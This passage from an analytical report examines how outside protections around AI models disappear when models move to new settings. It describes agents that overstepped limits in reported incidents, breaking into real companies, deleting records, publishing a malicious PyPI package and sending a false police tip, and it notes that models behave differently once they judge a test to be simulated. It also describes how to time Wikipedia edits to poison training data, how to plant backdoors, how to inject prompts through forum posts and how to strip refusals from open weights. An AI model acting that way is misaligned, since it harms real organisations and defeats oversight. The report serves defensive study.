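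Researchers without verification have more to lose from strict bans. Suppose a security researcher sends 5,000 messages a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of getting her account wrongly closed. By the formula for repeated attempts, she has a 39% chance of losing her account that year. An error rate that would hardly matter to an occasional user could make the service too unreliable for her work. She can appeal, but she may lose access for days while she waits.

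OpenAI's limits on permissive models may also apply to customers with zero data retention and to those who connect through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user. A hospital's security team might therefore have to choose between keeping its data private and getting the most useful model.

Access narrows further as the models improve. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to only a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. According to *GPT-6-Cyber*, from the software directory TrustList, an organisation needs OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity access, a further approval for this model, and a central login system for its staff. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably can't meet those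 conditions, though a large security company can do so fairly easily.

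## How moderated websites protect models that read them

Account bans and rate limits apply to people who write to a model. But a model also reads text by people who have no account with its provider. This text appears in its training data, in search results, and in the emails and forum posts it opens while working as an agent. To attack a model this way, someone has to post text on a page and keep it there until the model, or a program collecting data for it, reads the page.

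Many organisations reduce the hostile text that reaches AI models without thinking about AI. When a vandal adds a lie to a Wikipedia article, a volunteer often removes it within minutes. Forums delete spam and close the accounts that post it. Search engines try to rank deceptive sites low, so a chatbot that opens only the first few results may never reach them. Mail services move most fraudulent messages to a spam folder, where an assistant summarising the inbox probably won't look. The model's developer usually has no record of what these organisations filtered out.

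### Wikipedia edits timed for the next copy

Wikipedia's volunteers protect people who read the live site, but AI developers usually train on a copy of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, makes at regular intervals. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a malicious edit is on the page when the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. Researchers call this kind of attack data poisoning.

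In 2022, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia twice a month, starting on the 1st and the 20th. The program copied articles in order of their ID numbers, took nearly a day, and ran at about the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach an article by checking how long that had taken last time and adding it to the new start time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy. Roughly 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had lasted longer than that.

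A malicious edit fails if the attacker makes it after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer removes it before the program arrives. With the best timing, the researchers estimated, an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

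A well-timed malicious edit was about nine times as likely to be copied as one made at a random moment. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, and the copies were about 15 days apart, so a randomly timed edit had roughly a 0.7% chance of being live when the program copied the page.

The researchers worked from 18 months of edit history and did not try the attack themselves. They expected bans and limits on editing to stop anyone from reaching 6.5%. But an attacker who cared about a single article could keep restoring his edit.

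Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Or it could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors caught about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. Neither defence gives much protection to neglected articles, where bad edits can stay up much longer.

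Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 the foundation cut the copies to one a month and began publishing files from a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). An attacker now has half as many opportunities. But the engineers didn't mention poisoning, random order or a delay for corrections when they discussed the change, and they planned to keep producing one widely used file of articles with the old system. The 6.5% figure is for Wikipedia in 2022 and may be too high or too low today.

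### How few planted documents a model needs

Getting a few edits into a copy might matter even for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of bad documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

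Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. Planting 250 documents created the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

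At Carlini and colleagues' success rate, getting 250 edits into one copy of Wikipedia would take about 3,800 timed edits, and volunteers would very likely notice. An attacker could more easily publish 250 pages on their own website, where nobody would revert them. Wikipedia's volunteers protect only one source of training data, so developers have to filter the rest of the web themselves.

Souly and colleagues chose a fairly harmless backdoor, writing gibberish, because it is easy to measure during training. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, at the later stage where developers teach refusals, to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Again, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But further training on clean data gradually weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. These experiments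 don't show how many documents it would take to change what a model writes about a war.

State propaganda is a better test of that. Waight, Yang and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that state-controlled media in training data influences how models discuss politics. In a follow-up on the website solomonmg, a co-author reports that newer models complete phrases from such media substantially more often than the models in the original study did.

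DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. In November 2024, the archive held 37 English pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A year later, it held about 40,000. That is a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, but far more than 250.

A page in Common Crawl's archive doesn't necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave a version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training the first sentence of an article to see whether it would write the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state outlet RT that had been archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda pages this way because most are newer than the model.

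A Chinese operation called Glassbridge failed to get most of its articles into Common Crawl's archive because its pages load their text with a script. Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. This protection is accidental and would disappear if Glassbridge's web designers chose a simpler template.

### Search engines and the Pravda sites

DFRLab considers planted pages in search results easier to deal with than poisoned training data, because a provider can block the site. The argument over how much planted pages affect chatbots began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on ten chatbots it had tested with 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, according to NewsGuard. The network has about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study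 finds* (2025), and mostly republishes other people's material. Few people seem to read it, and The Decoder mentions one site with fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the suspicion that the operators are writing for machines.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts, had used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

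The citations came almost entirely from Copilot, and almost always in reply to very specific questions that only Pravda's stories covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, topics on which reliable pages are scarce. They argue that if the Kremlin had successfully groomed the models, the citations would also have appeared in replies to broad questions.

That is good evidence that the Pravda sites haven't changed chatbots' answers about Ukraine in general. It is weaker evidence against manipulation through search, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media said Russia had captured. According to GDI, Russia hadn't captured it, and no mainstream outlet had covered the supposed capture. The French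 model Mistral Large once answered that Russia had taken the village, and other times that there was no evidence of it.

Later audits gave very different results:

| Audit | Sample | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories, 10 chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 416 answers, 4 chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 answers, 5 models | About 17% |
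| GDI, 2026 | 256 answers, 2 models | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Nearly 90,000 answers, 5 models | Under 10% |

The think tank Demos asked AI models about claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that some answers backed the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. The rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news.

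GDI's 70% is much higher than these figures, but GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and counted answers even if the model attributed the claim or warned about it. If we count only answers that presented the claim as true, the figures are about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. The audits are therefore more compatible than they look. Chatbots seldom repeat these stories when reliable pages are available, and do so much more often when they aren't.

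Chatbots can also lack access to reliable pages that a human reader could find. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that good newspapers usually charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey is free to read. Even if a search engine ranked the newspaper first, the model might get its answer from a lower result that it could open.

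Results also vary by product. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test using 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the AI summaries above some search engines' results warranted more caution. Good results also may not last. NewsGuard found that Claude gave false information on only three of 45 prompts about Pravda's claims in May 2025, but did worse in 2026.

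### AI agents on Moltbook

A chatbot that reads a propaganda site can mislead its user, but an agent that reads a hostile post may also act on it. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents write the posts, had very little moderation when it became famous in early 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an assistant program that people often connected to their email and files. According to the security company Zenity, an agent regularly fetched new posts and might follow the links in them without a person checking first.

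De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher who joined by posing as a bot describes finding mostly spam and scams. The site's exposed database also leaked API keys, the credentials that programs use to log in. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that put the number at 1.5 million.

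There is also direct evidence that planted posts worked on some agents. Zenity's research arm, Zenity Labs, posted links on Moltbook and recorded requests from agents that followed them. Zenity says that agents also rephrased and spread its material on their own. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result, but a logged request is fairly strong evidence that an agent read a post and acted on it. It doesn't show that the agent would also give away a password.

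Other claims about Moltbook were predictions or guesses. Fortune (2026) reported that the programmer Simon Willison considered it the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster". *Moltbook Risk Assessment*, based on three days of data, counted 1.5 million agents and suggested that the silent majority might be a dormant botnet that prompt injection could activate. De Marzo and colleagues' study covered 185,000 active agents, about an eighth of that number, and many of the other accounts may have had no working agent. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* also describes the site as smaller and less autonomous than its publicity suggested.

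The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that a single actor was behind most of the prompt injection that researchers observed. On an ordinary forum, a moderator could have removed most of the danger by banning that person. They could have come back, since Moltbook didn't verify who was behind an account and new ones were easy to create. But even a slow moderator would have reduced the number of agents that read each malicious post.

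### Whether the models resisted or seldom met the material

A model may rarely repeat propaganda because it rejects it or because it seldom receives it. Alyukov and colleagues' results suggest some of both. Only 34 of their 416 answers cited a Pravda site, and only four of those 34 used it to support the false claim. However, citations are a poor record of what a model read. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations.

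GDI came closest to a proper test. It ran 34 matched questions on Claude with and without a block on 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the block and for one with it. But ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. The claims may have reached Claude through other pages that repeated them. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in 2025 but began citing its posts on VK, a Russian social media site, according to The Decoder.

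To tell whether a model resisted a planted claim or was just lucky, a researcher would also need to give it the planted page directly. The researcher could ask the same question with ordinary search results, with the planted page removed, with only the planted page, and with that page beside a reliable one. If the model repeated the claim mostly when the planted page was its only source, its good record would depend on search engines and newspapers. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude pointed out that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Doing this consistently would count as resistance by the model itself.

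On Moltbook, Zenity Labs recorded only the agents that followed its links, so its count doesn't show what share of the agents that read the posts ignored them. Researchers could run identical agents on two private copies of a forum, delete the hostile posts from one after ten minutes, and log every post each agent reads. The results from the unmoderated copy would show how well the model resists hostile posts on its own, and the difference between the two copies would show how much protection the moderator adds.

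Part of the test can be done for Wikipedia without an experiment, because its edit history is public. Anyone could count how many edits in a given copy volunteers later reverted as vandalism. That count would measure how much vandalism gets into the copy, replacing Carlini and colleagues' estimate of what an attacker could do.

### Moderators can change their rules

Wikipedia's volunteers and the people who fight spam on forums never agreed to protect AI systems, so they can change their methods without asking whether a model depends on them. In January 2026, Wikimedia stopped its mid-month copies before announcing the change. One user complained that this had broken his work, and an engineer agreed that Wikimedia should have given notice.

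The number of people doing this work could also fall. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, cites figures showing that visits to Wikipedia dropped by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and suspects a generational change in how people look for knowledge. The Wikimedia Foundation says it relies on people finding the site and joining as readers, contributors and donors. If fewer readers become editors, vandalism will probably last longer, and more of it will be live when the copying program runs.

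Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). A company that large might moderate the site more strictly, and agents that had looked reckless would then seem to behave better even though the models had not changed.

Developers can provide some of this protection themselves. A company that trains on Wikipedia could download a copy, wait a month, and drop any text that volunteers had since removed. This would apply Carlini and colleagues' second defence without Wikimedia's help. DFRLab recommends checking archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda before training. It considers smaller developers and those who release open-weight models the least likely to do this and the most likely to train on public archives.

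## What fails when a model moves to a less protected setting

A developer can clean its own training data, but it can't bring outside protections, such as Wikipedia's volunteer editors, to every setting where its model is used. Models often move to new settings. A company may publish the weights of a model it used to host, put the model into a second product, or connect a chatbot to a browser and a payment system. Each move removes different protections, and the model's earlier safety record applies only to the extent that the old protections are still in place.

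### From a hosted service to downloaded weights

Publishing a model's weights removes more protections than any other move. The developer's filters and account bans no longer apply, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that the developer can no longer update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but the new owner can remove them.

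Dombrowski and colleagues designed their toolkit to measure how much that matters. The direct method would be to ask a model realistic weapons questions and have experts mark the answers, but publishing such a test could itself be dangerous. The toolkit therefore multiplies two substitutes:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is measured on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The software records whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability, so the test measures knowledge even if the model would refuse to answer. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 separate, openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the change in this score when the researchers remove the safeguards, either by training the model further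 on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing its weights without training.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. Models with safeguards typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while models without them complied with up to 95%. If we apply those two compliance rates to every size and multiply them by accuracy, removing the safeguards raises the smallest model's score from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two scores with safeguards are almost the same, so someone who tested only models with safeguards would conclude that the largest model was no more dangerous than one 400 times smaller.

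The score is crude. A model that guessed every answer would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, and without refusals it could score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the score is too high if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They studied only two families of models, both with fairly basic safeguards. When they tested models whose safeguards had been removed, further training had typically made answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, whereas editing the weights had made little difference. Removing refusals therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less useful.

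### Refusals removed by subscription

Customers no longer have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026, the startup launched a version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Subscriptions start at $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026).

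Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the version with its safeguards removed was on sale about three days after the weights came out. Testing during such a delay can reveal problems, but anyone who has the weights can undo improvements to the model's refusals.

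GLM-5.3's abilities make this more serious than it was for the Llama models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. AISI estimates that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Filters and vetting on a closed model therefore give the public some months before a similar ability is available without them.

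GLM-5.2 may have had few refusals to remove in some areas. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive cybersecurity tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test. For tasks like these, any protection GLM's users had came from Z.ai's hosted service, so users who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves lost it.

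### Grok on X and in its own app

A model can also lose protections without leaving the company that made it. Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok through an account on X, where users can request images in public, and through a separate app and website. Around New Year 2026, people used the account on X to alter photographs to make women, and some children, appear nearly undressed.

On 9 January, X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account, but people who didn't pay could still make images in the separate app. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of its own reporters and published the results in early February. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in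 the second, sometimes after the reporters had said that the person in the picture didn't consent. Reuters noted that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before.

The fault had been obvious on X, so nobody needed to move the model to discover it. The later tests suggest that xAI had fixed the account on X more thoroughly than the model, but they don't prove it, because outsiders can't check whether the two products were running the same version. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context doesn't excuse the failures, at least when the reporters had told Grok that there was no consent.

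Something similar can happen when a business changes its cloud host. Microsoft's Azure screens prompts and replies by default, while customers of Amazon's Bedrock have to set up its guardrails themselves. A company that tested a chatbot on Azure and moved it to Bedrock could lose a filter that its engineers never chose and might not know about. The host can matter even for harmless work, as it did when Moonshot's own service blocked the questions about company reports.

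### Refused in words, carried out with a tool

In an ordinary chat, a harmful reply does nothing until a person acts on it. When a developer connects the model to tools, such as software for sending money or opening medical records, the model's output can cause harm without a person acting on it. The model may also refuse less often, even though its weights haven't changed and the provider's filters and account rules may still be in place.

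In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They used 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. They wrote each request in three matching forms: as a chat message, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that put pressure on the model. For the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when given the matching request with tools. A call was unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected patient data or leaving out a required approval.

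| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The 66% is the worst result, and it came from one model under pressure. Qwen and Llama refused harmful requests about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go ahead with them when it had tools, so a buyer could not have chosen between the two from a chat test. Command R looks the safest, but it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. If its developers made it use tools more often, its score could get much worse.

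Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by keeping the harmful request the same and changing the conditions around it. Telling the models to act like agents without showing them any tools made little consistent difference. When the models were shown the tools but had to answer in words, refusals fell in all eight models tested. They fell further when the models were told to act. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in conversation, 40% when shown the tools and 10% when told to use them.

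The models still recognised harm. Rodríguez and colleagues could read from a model's activations whether a request was harmful, but with tools the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal linked to refusal was weaker with tools in four of their five models. When they restored it to its chat level, most of the unsafe calls remained in every model except Gemma, and those that disappeared did so mostly because the model stopped calling tools. A developer therefore can't count on one simple adjustment to restore the chat behaviour.

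Gupta and colleagues reduced unsafe calls by adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions. Compared with neutral instructions, the reminder cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Their software never carried out the calls. A well-built banking system would reject a transfer that had no approval, so some of these calls would have done no harm. Whether a call causes harm depends on software that the model's developer may never have seen.

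All of these are open-weight models, and most are fairly small, but larger ones show signs of the same problem. In CAISI's tests, for instance, GLM-5.2 refused some requests but didn't refuse to develop exploits as an agent, though this compares different tasks rather than matched prompts.

### Agents that reached real websites

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered what some of its models had done in cybersecurity exercises that accidentally lacked one protection, isolation from the internet. Anthropic regularly runs these exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open in some exercises from one outside partner. As is normal in such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts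 around its public products.

Anthropic found four incidents in which models broke into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

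Anthropic's first explanation, in July, described something close to an operational failure, in which the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the exercise and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded much better. It already recognised that its target was a real company, and it became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

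These incidents show both a lost protection and a fault in the model. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises from the internet, and its tests suggest that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three it studied in depth. But in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The setting was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models.

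Many settings would not have revealed this fault. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed it, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Like the software error in the Therac-20, the fault could remain in a product with a good record until somebody removed the protection. None of Opus 4.7's instructions stated which systems it was allowed to attack, and a sentence saying so may have been the main protection missing.

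Testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, with the product's cybersecurity filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time, but no longer is.

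The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) look more like faults that ordinary use would have revealed. In October, Anthropic described models that got around a fee or an access token to reach data, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The detailed examples came from everyday tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms, and nobody had asked the model to attack anything. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia.

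Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It thinks clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of them, but adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. So it is hard to call those limits a protection the models had lost, because many customers would never have set them.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and in June one agent had broken into a data portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

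In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped letting its frontier models use the internet during training. *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) lists OpenAI's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, so the company evidently blames both the models and their surroundings.

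Keeping a model offline during development is sensible, but it adds another protection that won't be there when customers use the model. A model that behaves well offline may have had no opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so a laboratory incident can also make the eventual product look worse than it is.

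### Protections that survive or are waiting at the destination

Moving a model doesn't always make it much more dangerous. The intact Llama models refused most harmful requests without a company's filter, and DeepSeek-R1 kept its political restrictions when run on private computers. Models also keep some of their refusals when they are given tools. Gemma-4-12B still refused 78% of harmful requests when Rodríguez and colleagues told it to act, down from 93.5% in conversation, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 79%. These protections are weak against an owner who wants to remove them, but most people who download a model probably just want to use it.

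Losing a restriction doesn't always make a model less safe. QwQ-32B answered more political questions on private computers than on its official website, which is useful to anyone studying Chinese history.

The new setting may have protections of its own. Even Abliteration has a few. Its spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and Mills reports that business customers get audit logs and can add their own blocking rules. A hospital that runs a downloaded model may let only its own staff use it, which keeps out most of the strangers who attack a public chatbot. Sometimes the new setting is safer overall, but the developer doesn't control it and can't rely in advance on its being safer.

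Other harms later meet a defence outside the model, such as an email scanner that checks for phishing messages. The police in Philadelphia marked Claude's false tip as spam, but PyPI's checks on new accounts only slowed Mythos 5 down. These defences work best against what their operators already expect, and they can't stop harms that never pass through them, such as someone building a weapon at home from a model's advice.

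### What to retest before a move

The easiest way to prepare for moving a model is to list each protection it has now, who operates it, and whether it will exist in the new setting. The list should include both deliberate filters and accidental protections, such as a host's default settings, a website's moderators, or a tester's habit of working offline. If nobody knows whether a protection will exist in the new setting, whoever moves the model should test the model without it.

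Before publishing weights, a developer should measure the model's dangerous abilities with its refusals removed, because somebody will probably remove them within days. If the model is too dangerous without refusals, the developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights. A company that retrains a downloaded model has less to do, but it should repeat the refusal tests afterwards.

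When a model moves to a second product or a new cloud host, the tester should run the same prompts through both versions in the same week, mix in ordinary requests, and record the filters' decisions separately from the model's refusals. Grok's case suggests testing every route to the model, including the app that news reports didn't cover.

Before a model receives tools, testers should run tests that score its actions. They can give it working copies of the tools and check what it tries to do, as Gupta and colleagues did. They should also carry out the model's calls inside the copies and let the task run for many steps. Some tasks should be impossible to finish without breaking a rule. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, but has since added one.

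Testers can also miss a fault because they make too few runs. The UK institute saw problems in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who made ten runs would have about a 9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, 43 runs will miss it about 65% of the time. It takes roughly 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 300 runs of that length would take at least 3,000 hours, and few companies will do that much testing for every new tool.

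Even 300 clean runs would be weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so those runs can't establish what the models would have done on the real internet.

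The first weeks in the new setting should count as part of the test. The operator can start with few users and narrow permissions, and keep a way to stop the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model probing the edges of its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company that hosts its own agent can use something similar and loosen the limits as logs accumulate. A developer who publishes the model's weights can't do this afterward, so all the testing has to happen before release.
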